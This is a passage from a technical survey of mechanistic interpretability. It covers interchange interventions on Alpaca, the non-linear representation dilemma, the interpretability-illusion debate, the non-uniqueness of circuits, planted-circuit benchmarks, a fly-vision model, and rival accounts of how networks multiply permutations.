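Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, compared four algorithms on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. (This is Zhengxuan Wu, not the Wu who studied variance in circuit discovery.) They told Alpaca to say yes if a price fell within a given bracket, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and no otherwise. Alpaca was right 85 percent of the time. All four algorithms solve the task perfectly, so ordinary prompts give no reason to prefer one:

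- **Left Boundary** works out whether the price is above the lower bound, and checks the upper bound in its final step.
- **Left and Right Boundary** makes the two comparisons separately and says yes if both are true.
- **Mid-point Distance** finds the middle of the bracket and says yes if the price is within half the bracket's length of it.
- **Bracket Identity** stores the whole bracket as one variable and checks the price against it at the end.

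Swaps can distinguish between the candidate algorithms. Suppose the source has a price of 5.00 and a bracket of 3.00 to 8.00, and the base has a bracket of 2.00 to 6.00. The table shows the predicted answers for two base prices. Both prices are outside the base's bracket, so the answer without a swap is no.

| Value taken from the source | Base price 1.00 | Base price 7.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary: "above the lower bound" | Yes | No |
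| Mid-point Distance: 5.50 | No | No |
| Bracket Identity: 3.00 to 8.00 | No | Yes |

For example, with a base price of 1.00, Left Boundary now treats the price as above the lower bound. Its final step outputs "yes" because 1.00 is below 6.00.

Wu and colleagues used a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to swap. They tried seven layers and a range of token positions, and reported the best score for each algorithm:

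| Algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and Right Boundary | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point Distance | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket Identity | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

They accepted both boundary algorithms because their scores were at least as high as Alpaca's own accuracy of 0.85, which normally limits IIA. They rejected the other two. On a scale where a random rotation scores 0 and Alpaca's accuracy scores 1, the boundary algorithms get 1.14 and 1.03, Bracket Identity gets 0.48 and Mid-point Distance gets 0.40. The boundary algorithms also scored well only at particular layers and positions, while the other two had moderate scores everywhere.

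Only one of the six pairs is nested. Removing the right-hand comparison as a separate variable turns Left and Right Boundary into Left Boundary, so the larger algorithm makes all the smaller one's predictions and some more. Mid-point Distance and Bracket Identity are not nested, even though the bracket determines its midpoint, because Bracket Identity predicts the effect of changing the whole bracket, while Mid-point Distance predicts the effect of changing the midpoint but not the length.

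The study therefore gives a clear answer for the four non-nested pairs that compare a boundary algorithm with one of the others. It doesn't distinguish between the two boundary algorithms. The larger one scored slightly lower, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of locating two variables at once. The 0.02 difference between Mid-point Distance and Bracket Identity means little, because each score is the best of many positions and three training runs.

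Even the clear answer applies only to the tokens searched, which were those from the first digit of the price onward, plus one token before it as a control. The bracket comes earlier in the prompt, and a left-to-right model has to get it from there. The low score for Bracket Identity is evidence that Alpaca doesn't copy the bracket to the later tokens. Alpaca could still store the bracket where it appears and make the two comparisons later, in which case Bracket Identity and Left and Right Boundary would describe different stages of one computation.

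The learned locations transferred well to new settings. A rotation trained on the bracket 5.49 to 8.49 scored 0.94 there and 0.95 on the bracket 2.51 to 5.51. Adding irrelevant text before the instructions, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", lowered the score for Left and Right Boundary only to 0.83. As a control, Wu and colleagues ran the search on a randomly initialized model of the same size. The IIA reached at most 0.69, about the score from always giving the most common answer, and fell to 0 in the new settings.

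### When the mapping can be anything

DAS normally uses a rotation, which assumes that the network stores each variable in a linear subspace. The theory behind the method doesn't require this. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), for example, describes DAS with any learnable function that can be inverted. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on this function, every algorithm for a task can get a perfect IIA on every network that meets five assumptions:

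- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information.
- For every possible answer, each layer has some activations that produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable its own and leave at least one spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because the input can be recovered from the activations in any layer. The mapping can therefore compute any variable in the algorithm, put it in one coordinate and keep everything else in the remaining coordinates. After a swap, the inverse mapping only has to return activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer, so the mapping performs computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

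The cup hypotheses show how this affects a comparison. Take the four prompts from the causal scrubbing example and a network that uses only position. Suppose one layer holds two numbers:

- *p* is 1 if the cup in the question is in the second clause, and −1 if it is in the first.
- *q* is 1 if the blue cup is in the second clause, and −1 if it is in the first.

The network answers "Bob" if *p* is positive and "Ann" if it is negative. It never uses the color in the question, but the color equals *p* × *q*, which is 1 for blue and −1 for red. These are the best possible scores over all 16 base-source pairs when we swap one coordinate:

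| Mapping allowed | Position hypothesis | Word hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| None (swap *p* or *q* itself) | 100% | 50% |
| Any rotation | 100% | 62.5% |
| Any invertible function | 100% | 100% |

The mapping in the last row replaces (*p*, *q*) with (*p* × *q*, *q*) for the word hypothesis. We swap in the source's color, *p* × *q*, and keep the base's *q*. Inverting the mapping multiplies this color by the base's *q*, which gives the position of that color's cup in the base prompt. The network then outputs the cup's owner, as the word hypothesis predicts. The patching experiment can therefore distinguish between the position and word hypotheses only if we limit the mapping first.

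Sutter and colleagues also tested mappings learned from data. In one task, a small network receives four items and has to determine whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. When the mapping was a rotation, algorithms that compute one or both of these equalities scored much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the third layer no longer encodes these variables. When the mapping was a small neural network, the same algorithms scored nearly perfectly in every layer. A rival algorithm that copies the first item stayed near 50 percent with every mapping. Sutter and colleagues suspect that even their most flexible mapping was too small for this algorithm, since the activations seemed to contain the item's identity. The equality algorithms' higher scores could therefore depend on the size of the mapping.

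The most flexible mapping reached over 80 percent even on untrained copies of this network. In completing "Mary and John" sentences, flexible mappings aligned an algorithm almost perfectly with untrained language models of every size tested. The theorem does not cover these cases, because an untrained network doesn't solve the task.

### Proposed limits on the mapping

One proposal is to keep the mapping linear. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, rotations scored higher as the model learned the "Mary and John" task, while the most flexible mapping scored nearly 100 percent throughout. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the intuition that this makes the rotation more trustworthy. The rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task too. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings only to researchers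 who have reason to think the variable is stored linearly. Others have to weigh the mapping's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers who train probes faced the same trade-off and never agreed on a solution.

Another proposal requires the mapping to work on new kinds of input. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low. Some of their mappings for untrained networks did pass an ordinary held-out test, which is less demanding. The private test set in *MIB* is stricter because it uses names and objects that don't appear in the training data.

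Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to state which interventions a claim covers and which explanations those interventions cannot tell apart. For a comparison of algorithms, this would include stating which mappings are permitted. A researcher could also plot each algorithm's IIA against mapping complexity. If one algorithm has higher IIA with simple mappings but not with complex ones, it is the better explanation only if there is some reason to prefer simple mappings.

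The problem does not arise when the location of each variable is known in advance. Khanzadeh and colleagues built known locations into the 50 classifiers of digits that they tested for reliance on shape or color. For most trained networks, the locations are part of what researchers want to find out. Limiting the mapping may also leave several algorithms tied, since Méloux and colleagues counted many perfectly aligned algorithms in very small networks.

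### Does a successful swap find the variable?

A swap can produce the predicted answer even along a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input *x*. Its three hidden units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit carries the signal, because the first varies but is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is always 0.

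With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first and second units gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the disconnected unit's value differs between the two inputs, and the swap moves part of that difference into the dormant unit. Both directions have perfect IIA.

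Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using "Mary and John" sentences in which one name appears twice and the other is the correct answer. Earlier work had found that attention heads pass along the position of the repeated name, and that the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for this position in the MLP and another in the residual stream. They then patched each direction again after removing its disconnected part, which was the part canceled by the output weights for the MLP, and the part that does not affect three heads that copy the correct name for the residual stream.

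| Patched activations | Drop in preference for the correct name | Answers changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A drop of 100 percent removes the model's average preference for the correct name, and a larger drop reverses it. The MLP direction had a sizable effect on the preference, but most of that effect came from the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP did not reproduce it. The residual-stream direction passed the same checks. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion, and that similar directions probably exist in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. They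 still found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as real features of how networks represent information and make three main objections.

One concerns the test. In the copying network, the third unit also has a disconnected part, because some combinations of the second and third units cancel in the output. When Wu and colleagues removed that part, the swap from 1 to 5 gave only 1.8, so the correct direction would count as an illusion under the test. The output is 1.8 only if the shortened direction is left at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and the third unit passes, but so does the illusory direction. The test therefore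 cannot identify the correct direction in this network with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden units swaps the roles of the two directions. They argue that this reasoning doesn't apply to GPT-2, where the rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

Wu and colleagues also object to the measure of success. They repeated the experiment and got an IIA of 70 percent for the residual stream and 4 percent for the MLP, and they concluded that the method had failed to find anything in the MLP. But a large drop in preference doesn't always change the answer. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved and the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a model often combines several components, so a component is important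 if intervening on it halves the preference, even if that alone can't change the answer.

Wu and colleagues' last objection is to an experiment on changing GPT-2 XL's answers to factual questions, such as making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The illusory directions did change answers, but Makelov and colleagues trained each one on a single pair of facts, so it only had to learn to return the source's answer.

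On the "Mary and John" task, the two groups agree about the numbers and about which location is better supported. The MLP's IIA of 4 percent would not have led anyone to choose it. But the copying network shows that a high IIA isn't enough to establish a location, so it makes sense to patch the whole component as well.

### Different algorithms on different inputs

Sometimes no candidate algorithm has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) close to 100 percent. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask what an IIA of 70 percent means. The algorithm could be mostly right or a misleading account of the whole network.

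Researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and tested algorithms that differ in what the network has computed by a given layer. Up to layer 4, they could locate each number separately. By layer 11, only the full sum was left. Between those layers, no informative algorithm was fully accurate. The algorithm that adds the first two numbers first scored higher than the two that start with a different pair, probably because the model processes the numbers from left to right. The algorithm that computes the full sum in one step was perfectly accurate at every layer, but it doesn't specify any intermediate steps.

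They assign different inputs to different algorithms. For each algorithm, they test swaps between every pair of inputs, then collect as many inputs as possible while keeping the average success rate of swaps within the group above a chosen threshold. The algorithm with the largest group keeps those inputs, and the process repeats with the remaining inputs. Inputs that fit none of these groups go to the one-step algorithm. The strength of the combined explanation is the share of inputs assigned to the other algorithms. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) had used a stricter version that looked for the largest group of inputs where every swap worked.

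Pîslar and colleagues also trained the model to evaluate short logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", with 64 possible inputs. At a 100 percent threshold, one pair of algorithms together covered 88 percent of the inputs, while each alone covered less than half. At an 80 percent threshold, every algorithm covered all the inputs by itself, so coverage gave no reason to prefer any of them.

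Combining algorithms lets us ask which one is right for each input. Either algorithm alone is a special case of the combination, as with the mixture of position and word matching described earlier. *Mixing Mechanisms* reports such a mixture in language models. But the combination is also much more flexible than either algorithm alone. The same swaps are used to assign inputs to algorithms and to score the result, and swaps between inputs assigned to different algorithms don't count. If two algorithms each get half the inputs, about half of all possible swaps go unscored.

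The groups are also just lists of inputs, whereas Pîslar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a rule in which the network adds in one order if the first number is at most 3 and in another if it is 4 to 6. A rule like that could be tested on swaps that weren't used to choose it.

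## Experiments on networks small enough to list every explanation

Researchers usually stop searching once they find an explanation that works, so they don't learn how many others would also work. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could test every candidate explanation.

The networks were multi-layer perceptrons that computed logic functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The number of candidate explanations grows quickly with network size. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output has 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to choose which ones to keep. Adding one neuron to each hidden layer raises this to 2²⁸, or about 268 million.

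### Two ways to search

Méloux and colleagues divide interpretability research into two strategies. In one of them, "where-then-what", researchers start with a circuit and then ask what it computes. A circuit is perfect if its circuit error is zero, meaning that it gives the same answer as the network on every input. An interpretation assigns a logic gate to each neuron in the circuit and is perfect if its mapping is consistent at every step.

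In the "what-then-where" approach, researchers start with an algorithm and look for groups of neurons that hold its variables. A mapping is perfect here if its interchange intervention accuracy is 100 percent.

For one XOR network, the first strategy produced 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 perfect interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations of a function with four possible inputs. The second strategy produced 159 perfect mappings for just two algorithms, even though Méloux and colleagues counted only minimal mappings, which include no unnecessary neurons.

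Méloux and colleagues report that the problem persisted in larger networks and when they changed the length of training, added noise or trained one network on several tasks. Fewer than 2 percent of their networks had exactly one minimal mapping. In part of a network that classifies digits, they found 3,209 valid circuits.

### Which of these explanations conflict?

Under the definition given earlier, two explanations conflict if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition is broad enough to include pairs of explanations that a reader could accept together. For example, two circuits may differ only by a connection that doesn't affect the answer, or two mappings may locate the same variable at successive stages of one computation.

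Interpretations of a single circuit can conflict more seriously. Consider an invented network that computes XOR with two hidden neurons. The first adds the inputs, the second is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and the output is the first minus twice the second:

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

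The second neuron computes AND. If we read both 1 and 2 on the first neuron as "true", it computes OR, and the output step calculates "OR but not AND". If we read only 1 as "true", the first neuron computes XOR and the output step just copies the result. Both readings fit all four rows, but they place the XOR computation in different parts of the network.

A swap can decide between the OR and XOR readings. We run the network on 0, 0 but set the first neuron to 2, its value on 1, 1. The OR reading predicts an output of "true" and the XOR reading predicts "false". The output is 2, which matches the OR reading if we count anything above ½ as true. Both readings would have passed a consistency check on the four ordinary inputs.

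We could also read 0 as "true" on the first neuron and call the neuron NOR, but this only renames the values. A circuit with six hidden neurons has 2⁶ = 64 versions that differ only in how the values are named. If a count of 535.8 interpretations included all 64 versions of each, merging them would still leave about eight.

The evidence is mixed on whether different circuits in trained language models are real rivals. The copying circuits that Makou and colleagues extracted had different edges but worked on one another's prompts, and a smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, also measured what its alternative circuits do and found that they were not interchangeable. Finding different circuits therefore does not by itself show that the mechanisms differ. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*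 (2026) offers an algorithm for estimating whether two models share an interpretation without interpreting either one first.

### Choosing the smallest explanation

Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that works. This can shorten the list, but the 159 mappings for the XOR network were already minimal. "Minimal" also has several meanings, which Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate with a toy network. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and combines the outputs of six components by XOR:

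- Component 1 outputs *x*₂.
- Components 2 and 3 both output *x*₁.
- Components 4 and 5 both output *x*₁ XOR *x*₂.
- Component 6 always outputs 0.

The two copies of each repeated output cancel, so the network's answer is *x*₂. Of the 64 possible subsets of components, 16 give this answer on every input. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four standards:

| Standard | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
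|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any one or more components breaks it | 2, 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | 1 |

Five circuits are subset-minimal, and four of them leave out component 1. Only the strictest standard, smallest size, narrows the choice to one circuit, and in other networks several circuits could tie. Many search methods aren't designed to find the smallest circuit. They remove one component at a time, and Hadad and colleagues prove that repeating this until no single component can be removed guarantees only local minimality.

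The smallest circuit can also lead to wrong predictions about interventions. If we replace component 2's output with its value on an input where *x*₁ is different, the network's answer changes, which someone who believed that only component 1 mattered would not expect.

Méloux and colleagues suggest using stricter criteria based on causal abstraction, or requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test. They also question whether explanations have to be unique. Predicting or controlling a network may not require a unique explanation, but having several is a problem for understanding it. They also consider whether uniqueness might be unattainable without extra constraints, as in sciences where several valid theories coexist. In *Dead Salmons*, Méloux and colleagues later linked non-identifiability to false discoveries and unstable results in interpretability.

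### Does the result carry over to language models?

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for a second circuit that performs the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that completes "Mary and John" sentences when all other connections are set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, but both favored the correct name every time. Chen and colleagues found similar pairs for eight other benchmark tasks, with accuracies of at least 91 percent.

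The paper describes the overlap as close to chance. GPT-2 has about 32,500 candidate connections, so two random selections of these sizes would share about 46. The actual overlap is small, but it is twice the number expected by chance.

Chen and colleagues also ran the search 20 times. The circuits averaged 99.6 percent accuracy. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. Chen and colleagues take this small overlap as evidence against a shared core, but 20 random circuits would almost certainly have no connection common to all of them. The 11 shared connections were also over 90 percent accurate by themselves, and three of them together reached 86.7 percent.

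Removing those three connections from the circuits already found cut their average accuracy to 52.3 percent, barely better than guessing between the names. When Chen and colleagues barred the search from using the three connections, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80 percent. But they could find accurate circuits without these connections if they ran a separate search for each order of the names. The three connections therefore seem to be an essential core only if the two orders count as one task.

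Researchers can also list every subset of a few components in a large model. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) did this for groups of 12 neurons, each with 4,096 subsets, in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered questions that required two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from there to Scar. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from the first step alone to see whether the model would prefer "Simba" to "Scar".

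The full group of 12 changed the preference in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do it alone:

| Model | Cases with two separate subsets |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7 of 8 |

Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had lower confidence in its original answer, and in 4 of the 13 where it had higher confidence, although Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two groups after seeing some of the results. One reason for the difference may be that a small preference is easier to overturn. The experiment shows only which neurons can change the answer when someone intervenes on them, and these may not be the neurons that normally produce it.

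Both studies found alternatives in real models, but neither shows that the counts from the XOR network apply to such models. Chen and colleagues argue that the circuits in the toy networks differ in kind from circuits in transformers. They see the earlier work as evidence about superposition, in which a network stores many features in overlapping patterns of activation.

### Networks with planted circuits

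Listing every explanation shows how many pass a test, but not whether a method picks the right one. To check that, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know. Networks compiled by Tracr qualify, but most of their weights and activations are zero, which makes them very different from trained networks.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained 86 small transformers to contain chosen circuits. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified circuit for the "Mary and John" task. Training rewarded correct answers on ordinary inputs, the predicted answers after swaps inside the planted circuit, and unchanged answers after swaps outside it. Networks trained without the last requirement could pass all the swaps inside the circuit while other components still affected the output.

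Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these networks to compare five methods for finding circuits. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen connection in the planted circuit above one outside it. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did better than three of the other methods but not significantly better than the fourth, which adds up gradients along a path between two inputs. On a randomly chosen network, ACDC has about a 74 percent chance of scoring higher than a method that learns which components to keep (*p* ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison on a few tasks had found no significant difference between those two methods.

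These scores are for ranking individual connections and don't measure how often a method would choose the wrong one of two complete explanations. Makou and colleagues came closer to testing this with their positive control, in which small transformers either copied an answer from the prompt or recalled a memorized one, depending on a cue. Ablations had confirmed that the two rules used different components in six of the transformers, and the circuit-finding method detected the difference. But even six successes out of six would be compatible with a miss rate as high as 39 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

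The planted circuit can also depend on the intervention used to define it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found two different "true" circuits for the same Tracr network, one for setting activations to zero and one for replacing them with activations from other inputs. For example, if a connection always carries the value 5, setting it to zero might change the output, but replacing it with its value from another input could not. On two tasks, three discovery methods recovered the planted circuit perfectly when they used the same intervention that defined it. Gupta and colleagues saw a related effect in their own networks: setting components outside the planted circuit to zero could change the output.

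Chen and colleagues object that such benchmarks assume there is only one correct circuit, so a method that finds a different working circuit loses points. *InterpBench* partly avoids this problem by training its networks so that components outside the intended circuit don't affect the output. This also makes the networks less like GPT-2, whose training did not discourage alternative circuits.

### Competing claims about a model of fly vision

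A map of real neurons can also limit the possible explanations. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested mechanistic claims on flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system. Biologists' wiring diagrams determine which of its 64 cell types connect to which. Training the network to estimate motion in film clips set its remaining 734 parameters. There are 50 trained copies with the same wiring.

Dhawan first tested whether the wiring explains the model's behavior. In the reverse-phi illusion, a moving pattern that keeps switching between light and dark seems to move backward. In one version, 37 of the 50 copies registered backward motion, but so did all ten small and medium-sized image networks that Dhawan had trained without fly wiring. This result is therefore no evidence that the wiring explains the response. Real flies also turn in response to certain stationary patterns of light and shade. Dhawan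 had predicted that at least 35 copies would respond as flies do to both the pattern and its mirror image, but none did.

The next tests were on the mechanism inside flyvis, a model with 604 classes of connection, each covering all the contacts from one cell type to another. Dhawan replaced the signal in each class separately, in ten copies of the model and for two motion tasks, and used the measured effects as the ground truth. The ranking of classes by effect depended on whether the replacement was zero, an average from other clips, or the signal from the other task. On average, only five or six classes were in the top 20 under all three replacements.

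Dhawan estimated these effects from gradients. Estimates designed for averaging had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the true effects of averaging, but estimates designed for zeroing had a correlation of only 0.13. Both versions still separated the top 20 connections from the rest well, scoring 0.97 and 0.93 on the same kind of ranking measure as in *InterpBench*, so the mismatch did much less harm to the list of important connections than to the estimated sizes of the effects.

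When Dhawan replaced the other connections' signals with their averages on the same clip, sets with a median of 4.5 connection classes seemed to reproduce the behavior in 16 of 20 cases. Only three of those sets contained any path from the model's light-sensitive cells to its output, so the rest could not have been real circuits. The averages themselves had carried information about the clip. When Dhawan used zeros instead, no set of up to 60 classes passed in any of the ten copies.

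Dhawan then tested claims about whole cell types in all 50 copies. In flies, T4 and T5 cells detect the direction of motion. The first test below used eight clips, and the other two checked whether T4 and T5 kept their preferred directions and enough of their selectivity.

| Claim | Copies that met the criterion |
|---|---|
| Silencing T4 and T5 leaves the model's motion estimate intact on at most two clips | 40 of 50 |
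| The motion pathway known from anatomy is enough to preserve T4 and T5 tuning | 4 of 50 |
| A step-by-step search finds some set of cell types that preserves it | 25 of 50 |

Dhawan had predicted that the known pathway would be a sufficient circuit in at least seven of the first ten copies, but it was sufficient in only one. It beat all 20 random sets of the same size in 35 of the 50 copies, so the anatomy was informative even though it rarely gave a sufficient circuit.

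The circuits also differed at a finer level of detail. In six of the first ten copies, the search succeeded after adding between four and nine cell types to a common core. Those types added 71 to 164 connection classes, but Dhawan could remove all but 13 to 31 and still meet the criterion. Many of the decisions to remove a class were close, so another run could have kept different connections. Only two of the six sets of cell types passed a stricter criterion, which also required the strength of the cells' directional responses to stay between half and twice the original.

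The differences between copies are a reason not to draw conclusions from one trained network, but the tests may have caused some of them. The search adds one cell type at a time and stops after 15, so it could have missed a working set in the 25 copies where it failed. Silencing T4 and T5 also removes eight of the 34 cell types that feed the model's final motion estimate. A large effect could therefore occur because those cells feed the estimate directly, rather than because the rest of the network depends on them.

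## Disputes over how small networks do group and modular arithmetic

Unless researchers planted a network's circuit themselves, they don't know the right answer in advance, and they can disagree even about a network with 128 neurons and a task that mathematicians understand completely. For example, two teams trained the same kind of network to multiply permutations and described different algorithms. Researchers have a similar dispute about networks that do modular addition, which means adding numbers around a circle, as on a clock face.

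### Permutations, cosets and representations

A permutation rearranges a row of items. Suppose cards 1, 2 and 3 start in positions 1, 2 and 3. Permutation *a* swaps the cards in positions 1 and 2. Permutation *b* moves the card in position 1 to position 2, the one in 2 to 3, and the one in 3 to 1. The product *ab* means doing *b* and then *a*. Card 1 moves to position 2 and back to 1, card 2 moves to 3 and stays there, and card 3 moves to 1 and then to 2. So *ab* swaps cards 2 and 3. Doing *a* first would swap cards 1 and 3 instead.

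A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two members into another member. One member changes nothing when combined with any other, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. For example, the six permutations of three cards form the group S₃. The disputed networks mostly learned S₅, the group of 120 permutations of five cards, which has 14,400 ordered pairs to multiply.

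A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group. For example, the two permutations in S₃ that leave card 3 in place form a subgroup. One changes nothing, and the other swaps cards 1 and 2. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a coset. For this subgroup, multiplying from the left sorts the permutations by where they send card 3, while multiplying from the right sorts them by which card ends up in position 3.

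A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that the product of two members gets the product of their matrices. For permutations of three cards, we can use 3 × 3 matrices of zeros and ones that show where each card goes. These matrices all leave the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged. Removing that direction leaves the standard representation, whose 2 × 2 matrices rotate and reflect an equilateral triangle. It is irreducible, meaning it doesn't split into smaller representations. Another irreducible representation, the sign, assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest.

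### Two algorithms for the same network

The network looks up a list of numbers for each of the two permutations and adds the lists. Each hidden neuron receives one of the sums and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer combines the results into a score, called a logit, for every possible product, and the product with the highest logit is the network's answer.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network works with matrices:

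1. Look up the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) of a representation ρ.
2. Use the ReLUs to multiply them, which gives ρ(*ab*).
3. Score each candidate answer *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹).

If *c* is the right answer, the matrix in step 3 is the identity, which has the largest possible trace.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, proposed that each neuron tests for membership in a coset, such as "card *i* ends up in position *j*". In the three-card example, let the positions have the values *v*(1) = 1, *v*(2) = 0 and *v*(3) = −1. The neuron receives two numbers:

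- From *a*, the value of the position that *a* sends to *j*.
- From *b*, minus the value of the position to which *b* sends card *i*.

The numbers cancel if both positions are the same, which is exactly when *ab* sends card *i* to *j*. Otherwise the sum is positive or negative. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the network needs other neurons with different values that fire in those cases. When a neuron fires, it lowers the logits of all permutations that send card *i* to *j*, relative to the others.

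With *a* and *b* as above, the test for "card 1 in position 1" gives 0 − 0 = 0, because *b* sends card 1 to position 2 and *a* sends position 2 to 1. The test for "card 1 in position 3" gives −1 − 0 = −1, so a neuron with the signs reversed fires and lowers the score of every permutation that puts card 1 in position 3. The right answer is the only candidate whose score no neuron lowers.

These algorithms can give equivalent logits. Suppose the coset tests work perfectly and a candidate loses one point for each card it puts in the wrong place:

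| Candidate | Cards in the right place | Matrix score | Coset score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Three of the wrong answers | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| The other two wrong answers | 0 | −1 | −3 |

The scores always differ by 2, because the trace in the standard representation is the number of cards in the right place minus one. So outputs alone can't distinguish between these idealized versions.

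### Which observations each account explains

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups and analyzed one S₅ network in detail. Its logits correlated at 0.77 with the traces of the standard representation and at 0.51 with those of the sign representation. Together, the two sets of traces explained 85 percent of the variance in the logits. The same two representations accounted for almost all of the input weights and 94 percent of the output weights.

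The evidence for matrix multiplication came from the hidden neurons. In those that used the standard representation, the input matrices explained 77 percent of the variance and the product matrix ρ(*ab*) explained only 11 percent. But removing the input parts did not change the loss, while removing the product part raised it from 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the 4.79 of a network that treats all 120 answers as equally likely.

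Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. For each neuron and subgroup, they measured the ratio of the input's variance within the subgroup's cosets to its total variance. For most neurons, this ratio was below one in a million for at least one subgroup. Removing every neuron with a ratio of 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks, and the other two were still at least 98 percent accurate.

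Stander and colleagues argue that cosets also explain most of the earlier evidence. The logits correlate with traces because the network in effect counts the cosets that *ab* and *c* share, as in the table above. Both accounts also predict that removing the relevant weights will ruin performance. Stander and colleagues could not find evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. They list four observations that they say only cosets explain:

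- Neurons respond almost identically to all members of a coset.
- Subgroups and irreducible representations don't correspond one to one. S₅ has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations, and networks sometimes built circuits for the same kind of subgroup on different representations.
- Neurons for the same coset have similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81 percent. For neurons that share only the type of subgroup, the average is about zero.
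- Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value lowers the loss.

This list doesn't settle the dispute, because the coset account also has a gap. Chughtai and colleagues observed that each neuron uses a single irreducible representation, but a function that is constant on cosets can mix several and usually includes a constant part as well. Neither account therefore encompasses the other, in the econometric sense of predicting the other's results.

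### Interventions that did not separate the accounts

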